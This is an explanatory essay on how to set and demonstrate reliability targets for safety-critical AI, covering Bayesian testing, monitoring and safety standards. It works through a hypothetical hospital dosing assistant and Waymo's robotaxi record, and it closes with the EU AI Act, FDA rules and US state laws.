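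*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions formal analysis of the code, the system's record in earlier use, the record of similar systems and improvements in how developers work as sources of prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues put most weight on simple safety programs that can override the main system. A program that stops a car does not have to use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The dosing assistant's equivalent would be a program that blocks any dose outside the range in the drug reference.

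A developer's record is harder to use. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes in eight similar projects support a 90% belief that the next will succeed. But a success here means a failure rate below one in a million, and showing that for each earlier assistant would have taken 3 million trials without a failure. The hospitals also could not reuse in the test any trial that had helped to form the prior.

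The method therefore relies less on the test and more on the argument made before it. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for driverless cars. A language model's code reveals little about its errors, so 90% belief in an error rate a tenth of the target would be hard to justify. The blocking program could support that belief for extreme overdoses, but not for a plausible dose that fails to account for the patient's kidney function.

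### When the trials may not be independent

All these figures assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a model with a second unknown, the chance that a trial fails if the one before it failed. If that chance is 100%, every trial repeats the result of the first. An assistant with a failure rate just above the limit would then pass a test of any length 99.999% of the time. Something close to this could happen if all the test questions were easy, or if the grader missed the errors.

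Suppose the hospitals are still 90% confident that the assistant's error rate is one in a million, but also see a 1% chance that the rate is above the limit and the trials all repeat each other.

| Clean trials | Posterior confidence, independence certain | Posterior confidence with the 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 300,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
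| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 5,000,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

After enough trials without a failure, further successes make the hospitals less confident. An assistant that fails once in a million trials has less than a 1% chance of completing 5 million without a failure, so a faulty test becomes the better explanation for the lack of failures. Confidence rises and falls in the same way in the paper's nuclear example. This pattern disappears if the assessor believes there is some chance that the system has no faults.

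An isolated failure can even help here, because it shows that the test can detect failures. If enough clean trials follow, posterior confidence can approach 100%. The hospitals can get some of the same reassurance with less effort by planting wrong doses and checking that the grader flags them.

### Counting a failure that has since been fixed

If the assistant gives one wrong dose during the test and the developer corrects the cause, the hospitals could restart the test from zero with the new version. Under a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997, the assessor instead keeps all the earlier trials, counts the failure, and assumes that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops this rule further.

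In their example, testing must show a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total with one failure. A failure anywhere in the original test therefore requires at least 4,627 further demands, slightly more than starting again would. Salako and Muhammad also used the worst prior that agrees with the uniform one on three ranges of failure rates. In one version, the totals rose to 46,861 without a failure and 52,320 with one, so the lower totals had depended mostly on the uniform prior's smooth shape.

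The timing of a failure determines which rule is stricter for setting an upper bound on the failure rate. After a failure at trial 50,000, the dosing assistant would need 300,000 more trials if the hospitals started again and 424,000 more if they counted the failure. After a failure at trial 250,000, starting again would still require 300,000 more trials, but counting the failure would require only 224,000. The hospitals could demand whichever is longer, to protect themselves both from a repair that did nothing and from one that introduced a new fault.

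### Sharing evidence between kinds of question

HIP-LLM, a method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, shares evidence between related tasks. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. The method assumes that the success rates of the subdomains in one domain come from a common Beta distribution with an unknown average and spread. The estimate for a subdomain with few results therefore draws on results from the others in its domain, while the estimate for one with many results depends mostly on its own. The method does not share evidence between domains.

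Assessors give their beliefs as ranges. They might say that a model is right on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and that this belief deserves as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. The method then produces a range of posterior distributions. It combines the subdomains according to the operational profile, and can predict the chance that the next *n* tasks will all succeed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on four models. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If questions like those on the second test rise from 10% to 90% of use, GPT-4o's expected success rate falls from about 87% to 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers it from about 89% to 85%. In a simulation with 1,900 results and a true success rate of 58.6%, the method's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it used the correct profile.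 The published results for larger samples are hard to interpret because two of the three ranges of medians lie outside their 90% intervals.

These success rates are far from 99.999%, and borrowing is riskier when errors are rare. In the general hospital, the estimate for newborns would combine their 1,500 trials with evidence borrowed from almost 300,000 others. If the assistant fails mainly on newborns, the borrowed evidence would make it look safer for them than it is. The method also uses only smooth Beta priors within its ranges, so unlike conservative Bayesian inference, it does not search for the worst prior.

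### Confidence bootstrapping

A hospital that can't yet show a low failure rate may still be able to show that the next month will probably pass without harm. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how far small-scale use without failures supports a larger next stage, an approach they call confidence bootstrapping.

The simplest version starts from a belief *P* that the system will never fail. If it does have faults and fails at an unknown rate *q*, the chance of a clean next period is

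[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(past + future)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^past]

where "past" and "future" are numbers of uses. The assessor takes the value of *q* that makes this chance smallest. A system with a very high *q* would already have failed, and one with a very low *q* will hardly fail in the next period, so the worst value lies in between. The result depends only on *P* and on the length of the next step compared with the past.

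| Prior belief that the system never fails | Next step supported at 95%, as a multiple of past use | The same in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.1 |

With a 92% belief, one clean year supports confidence in five more for a fleet of constant size. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, the fleet does those five years' worth of driving in only about 17 months. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period it can be confident about to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months. The last row of the table shows the method's limit, since an assessor must already be almost 95% sure to look a hundred times further ahead than the record goes.

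Nobody should believe that the dosing assistant will never fail. Bishop and colleagues suggest assuming a very low failure rate instead of zero, over periods short enough that the difference hardly matters. If the hospitals are 92% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, 2,000 answers without a failure on one ward give them roughly 94% confidence that the next 10,000 will also contain none. Across all the hospitals, the assistant gives 10,000 answers in about nine hours, so the method suits a trial on a few wards, where a pharmacist can check every answer.

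The system, its users and their questions also have to stay the same, or at least become no more dangerous. One test car can't represent all the regions where a future fleet will drive, nor can one ward represent a hospital. Under the simple version, a single failure also removes all confidence. Even an assistant that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of failing within about 10,000 answers, so the hospitals would soon need a method that tolerates some failures.

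### Monitoring after release

After release, the hospitals will look at the results every week, and an ordinary upper bound does not allow for that. The score used earlier for tests that stop early can provide a running bound. After *n* answers with *k* confident errors, it is approximately

upper bound = (3.33 + 2.56 × *k*) ÷ *n*

With 95% confidence, this bound stays above the true error rate at every moment, however often anyone checks the results. After two errors in a million answers, the bound is 0.84 errors per 100,000 answers. If the test size had been fixed at a million beforehand, the bound would be 0.63, so allowing checks at any time makes it about a third higher.

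The hospitals also need an alarm. They could start a second score at 1, multiply it by 3 after each error and by 0.99998 after each correct answer, and stop the assistant if the score reaches 20. An assistant at or below the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm. Three errors within the first 15,000 answers would trigger the alarm. An assistant with three times the permitted error rate would trigger it after about ten days on average.

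A long good period makes this alarm slow. If the assistant runs for a year at half the limit and then becomes six times worse, the score will have fallen so low that the alarm takes more than another year to sound. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The alarm then stays quick, but it will eventually sound even for a good assistant, so the hospitals would have to choose how often they can accept a false alarm.

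None of this works for errors that nobody reports. A patient who dies after a wrong dose may seem to have died of the illness, and a nurse who followed the assistant may never learn that it was wrong. If staff report one wrong dose in ten, ten reports a year mean about 100 errors, and a bound calculated from the reports is ten times too low. The arithmetic is the same as for a grader that misses errors, but here nobody has measured how many errors go unreported.

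A random audit doesn't depend on reports. If pharmacists checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day, they would check 365,000 a year, more than a full zero-failure test requires. This would take about 12,000 hours, which seven full-time pharmacists could cover. Indirect signs of danger are easier to collect but less reliable. For example, companies that test driverless cars in California report how often a human takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating this figure as a measure of safety rewards companies for improving the figure rather than safety.

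### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars have gone through this process in public. Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND in 2016 that a zero-failure test would take about 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. The test then took 69 million miles with a 90% prior belief that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with a 10% belief.

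Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reports that it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the remaining distance was less than a week's driving.

Reaching 275 million miles would complete the test only if none of those miles involved a death, and Waymo's main measure of severe crashes can't show this because it combines deaths with serious injuries. A test designed to allow for one death would need about 435 million miles, and one designed to allow for two would need 578 million. Waymo has also changed its software while accumulating its miles, and it drives mostly on city streets, while the death rate in the RAND calculation is a national average that includes motorways.

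A death also raises the question of what counts as a failure. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi and dies, the software may have done nothing wrong. Bishop and colleagues would exclude such a crash, because their method covers only mishaps that the self-driving function causes. A comparison with human drivers has to include it, because the human figures include such crashes. The company has to choose which rule applies before any crash happens. Zhao and colleagues describe how a company may be tempted after a death to call it bad luck, keep its prior belief and ask for more miles. They cite the Uber crash in Arizona as an accident that raises this issue.

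The record is already strong for less rare outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 instead of 58. With three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Crashes that caused any injury and crashes in which an airbag opened were each 82% less frequent.

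Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its figures show as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would average only about two over that distance, with a 15% chance of none.

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The analysis used federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough for police to record, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. A larger share of its crashes happened in the dark, although its laser and radar sensors don't need light.

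### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Critics object that the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A robotaxi that beats this average may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver, which would matter to a careful person deciding whether to ride in one. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate for that kind of driving can't be calculated.

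This objection matters less for severe crashes because the gap is so large. An attentive driver would have to be about seven times safer than average before Waymo's record stopped showing an advantage at 95% confidence. For crashes with any injury, the advantage is smaller and the data are weaker. Federal estimates suggest that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

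Waymo does not correct the human rates of severe crashes or airbag deployments for underreporting, so any missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are. It does adjust for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Outside researchers can check these choices only because Waymo publishes its mileage. TechSpot notes that American companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for a company that does not publish its mileage.

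### Who bears the risk of the test

Staged release tests a system on people who may never have agreed to take part. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has not agreed to the risk. The company receives the income if the test goes well. Patients whose nurse consults the dosing assistant are in much the same position as the pedestrian.

One reply is that people also die when release is delayed. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so people who had no choice about the risk benefited too. But nobody knew this when the first cars went out. The case for release then rested on prior evidence alone, which is why Zhao and colleagues say that prior confidence has to be high before testing on public roads begins.

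Another reply is that small steps keep the risk small. At the human fatality rate, a pilot of a million miles has about a 1% chance of a death, and even cars ten times as dangerous would have about a 10% chance. A small pilot limits the total harm but doesn't give anyone a say in it. A fairer arrangement would probably need published results, a regulator that can stop the test, and compensation that doesn't depend on proving fault.

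The hospitals can run the assistant on real questions for 11 days without showing anyone its answers, while doctors and pharmacists choose the doses as before. This provides 300,000 trials at no risk to patients. Car companies cannot fully test driverless cars this way, because other people on the road react to what the car does.

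## Choosing a reliability target

The size of the hospitals' test depends on their target of one confident wrong dose in 100,000 answers. There are four common ways to choose such a target. With plausible invented figures for the dosing assistant, they produce targets that differ by up to a factor of 500.

### A cap on expected harm

The hospitals could start from the harm they are willing to accept and work backwards:

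expected harm per year = uses × error rate × chance of going uncaught × severity

Suppose an AI assistant gives 10 million dosing answers a year, staff fail to catch one wrong dose in ten, and one in ten of the uncaught wrong doses causes a serious injury. If at most one serious injury a year is acceptable, the permitted error rate is 1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), or one in 100,000.

The result is only as accurate as the last two factors. If staff come to trust the assistant and miss half of its errors, the target tightens to one in 500,000. If instead only one uncaught wrong dose in 100 causes a serious injury, the target loosens to one in 10,000.

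Engineers who work on functional safety, the safety of automatic control and protection systems, defend this approach. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes their main standard, IEC 61508, as an attempt to quantify risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The older approach was to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it.

A simpler version sets one rate for each class of use. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes at most one failure per 1,000 requests for medical triage, credit decisions and similar uses, counting a critical failure as three failures and a minor one as half. Under this limit, the dosing assistant could make about 3,300 critical errors a year, 33 times the hospitals' limit for all confident wrong doses. Bajaj says the figure is consistent with banking and consumer-protection rules but does not derive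 it from them. The weights also rise too little with severity for harms with a heavy tail.

### Human performance

Another approach is to require that the assistant do at least as well as people. Suppose an audit finds that doctors and pharmacists answering dosing questions themselves confidently give a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers. Showing parity would then take only 3,000 trials with no such error. Waymo makes a similar comparison for its robotaxis. But Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, note that users often expect lower error rates from AI than from people, so the hospitals might ask for a tenfold improvement, to one in 10,000.

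The human error rate is an estimate. If the audit covered 10,000 answers and found ten errors, the 95% interval runs from about one in 2,100 to one in 540. A fair comparison also requires that the people and the assistant have the same questions, the same graders and the same definition of a confident error, which excludes a doctor saying "I'm not sure, let me look it up."

An assistant that makes errors as often as doctors do may still let more wrong doses reach patients, because colleagues may catch fewer of its errors. If doctors make one error in 1,000 answers and colleagues miss a tenth of those errors, a wrong dose reaches a patient once in 10,000 answers. If colleagues miss half of the assistant's errors, the same error rate would let through five times as many wrong doses. To match the doctors' outcomes, the assistant could make only one error in 5,000 answers.

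### A tolerable limit, then further reduction

British safety regulators set an upper limit on risk and also require operators to reduce risk below that limit until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Nobody may run a system whose risk exceeds the limit. If the risk is below the limit, the operator must still adopt each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

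Suppose the hospitals set the limit at one in 10,000. They can buy a program that checks doses against patients' records, costs $500,000 a year and halves the number of errors. Each error costs $6,000 on average, as in the earlier Pareto example.

| Error rate without the program | Errors prevented per year | Harm prevented | Cost as a multiple of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | $3 million | 0.17 |
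| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | $300,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | $30,000 | 17 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify the program only in the first row. Under ALARP, the hospitals would probably have to buy it in the second row too, because a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The final error rate therefore depends on which measures exist and what they cost, and the hospitals would have to review it as better checks become available.

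### The harm of not deploying

The last method compares the assistant's error rate with the error rate without it. Suppose no pharmacist is on duty at night, and junior doctors working from memory get one dose in 200 wrong. An assistant that errs once in 500 answers would fail all the other tests, but it would prevent 60% of those errors.

Kalra and Groves made this case for driverless cars in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. Suppose people make 10,000 dosing errors a year, today's version of the dosing assistant would make 2,000, and a version due in a year would make 100. Waiting for the better version would result in 8,000 more errors. Releasing today's version would do more harm than waiting only if it delayed the better one by more than about four years.

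The argument is weaker if the hospitals have other options. If they could hire a night pharmacist, for example, the right comparison would be with the pharmacist.

| Method | Target for the dosing assistant | Clean trials at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of not deploying, at night | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Parity with people | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tolerable limit, before further reduction | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
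| Cap on harm, if staff miss a tenth of errors | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The hospitals could reasonably treat parity with people as the minimum and the cap on harm as the target. Parity alone would allow 10,000 confident wrong doses a year, and a hospital would struggle to defend accepting that many if it could cheaply avoid most of them.

### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses failures per demand for functions that act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or constant use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the amount of failure-free use that Annex D of the standard gives for each level.

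| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
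| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |

These are zero-failure tests for the strict end of each band. The hospitals' target matches the strict end of SIL 4, the highest level, but only on the scale for rare demands. The assistant is in constant use, and across all the hospitals it would make one error about every 88 hours, which is about 1,000 times too frequent even for SIL 1 on the hourly scale. Ladkin notes that the standard generally does not cover medical equipment, so the comparison is only an analogy.

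### "Proven in use" and its critics

Few manufacturers can test anything for 3 billion hours, so IEC 61508 relies mainly on development practices that become stricter with each level. It also offers a "proven in use" route for components that already have a long record. The definition, quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), requires showing that dangerous design faults in the component are unlikely enough that every safety function using it can reach its required level.

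The conditions are strict. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software and the processor must be exactly the same throughout, and the record must cover a year or more. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that, for its two highest levels, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience, and documentation of even minor changes.

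Critics doubt that ordinary software can meet such conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls the guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". The software version and the mix of inputs must not change, and the operator must have noticed every failure. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help, because a small change in inputs can send a program down a completely different path. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes Annex D as "sparse and sometimes misleading". Germany's national committee judged the criteria inappropriate, according to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Ladkin, 2013).

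Daniels and Tudor give an example of how a long record can mislead. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

The dosing assistant's developer would probably update it well before the year ended. Each update would end the record, so the route discourages retraining that might make the assistant safer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standards do not specify how much evidence from before a change should count after it.

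A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication, and voting closed on 13 November 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry for part 7, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new wording, explanations and examples for "proven in use". Its entry for part 1, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, mentions a clarification about AI in the standard's scope but gives no error rates for AI.

### Dividing a target between the assistant, checks and users

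A target for the whole system has to be divided among the sources of error, because their errors add up. If the hospitals allow ten confident errors per million answers, they might allot six to familiar questions, two to kinds of question missing from the test, and two to changes after the test. Showing a rate of six per million takes 500,000 trials without a confident error, instead of the 300,000 needed for ten per million.

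If successive checks are independent, their miss rates multiply. Suppose at most one wrong dose per million answers may reach a patient, and a checking program and a nurse each miss 10% of wrong doses. Together they miss 1%, so the assistant may make one error in 10,000 answers. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that makes both fail, together they miss 1.8%, and the assistant may make only about one error in 18,000 answers.

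*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives a formula for a complex system backed by a program so simple that it may contain no faults at all:

failure rate = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A* × *B*

*A* is the complex system's failure rate, *B* is the probability that the simple program is faulty, and *C* is the probability that a common cause defeats both. With *A* and *B* at one in 1,000 and *C* at one in 100,000, the result is 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from *C*, so lowering *A* or *B* would barely reduce it.

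For the hospitals, the simple program could be the one that blocks doses outside the range in the drug reference, but the formula would then apply only to extreme doses.

The share of errors that users are expected to catch is the hardest to defend, because people's vigilance changes with experience and workload. A developer who relies on nurses to catch 90% of errors should have to measure that rate in the wards where the nurses will use the assistant.

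### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires numerical thresholds for high-risk systems but lets providers choose the numbers. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They must also reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Together, these two requirements are close to ALARP. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which providers must declare in the instructions for use.

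These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the dosing assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the later date would probably apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists late technical standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

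In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration sets no general error limit for AI in medical devices. It reviews each device's performance separately, often by comparison with a product already on the market. Its rules do set numerical limits for some products. The manufacturer of a glucose monitor that can work with an automatic insulin pump must show, with 95% confidence, that more than 99% of the monitor's readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL are within 40% of the blood value. This requirement has the same form as the hospitals' claim, but its limit is one error in 100.

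State laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, deal mainly with safety plans and incidents. California already requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these requirements sets an error rate for a model's answers, so a developer could pass such an audit without anyone learning how often its model gets a dose wrong.

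### How a safety case connects the number to its assumptions

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each claim to evidence and to the assumptions behind it. For the dosing assistant, the main claim is the hospitals' target, and the argument could run as follows:

| Evidence | Assumption | Upper bound per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 trials without a flagged error | Trials are independent, and the version is the one in use | 0.50 |
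| The grader catches at least 90% of known errors | Real errors are no harder to catch | 0.56 |
| Questions come from last year's records | No tested kind of question becomes more than 1.5 times as common | 0.83 |
| A form blocks most untested drugs | Untested questions add at most 0.1 errors | 0.93 |

The final bound narrowly meets the target. If some kinds of question became twice as common, the bound would rise to 1.2. An inspector can see from the table which assumption to challenge, and the hospitals can see which changes should trigger a new test.

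The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error in the test. If the hospitals think there is a 10% chance that one of the assumptions is false, that doubt is larger than the 5% from sampling, and more trials of the same kind won't reduce it.

### The dispute over false precision

Daniels and Tudor argue that failure rates for software give exaggerated confidence. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every run, but a program's stored data and surroundings change. They point instead to aviation, where regulators set no failure rate for software. In nearly 30 years, they write, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They recommend mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. (Tudor's company makes tools for this.)

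Their objection is weaker for the dosing assistant than for flight software. If each question starts a new session and the version is fixed, earlier answers can't affect later ones. Proof is also less useful here, because nobody has a complete specification of the right dose for every patient.

They also point out that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. This point applies fully to AI assistants. An assistant that follows an outdated drug reference would pass any test whose graders used the same reference.

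A target can also look more exact than the judgments behind it. If the hospitals know the share of uncaught errors and the share that cause serious injury only to within a factor of three each, their cap of one injury a year gives a target between one in 11,000 and one in 900,000. They should publish that range and explain why they chose one in 100,000. Without a number, the uncertainty would remain, and nobody could judge whether 30,000 clean trials, or even 3 million, were enough.
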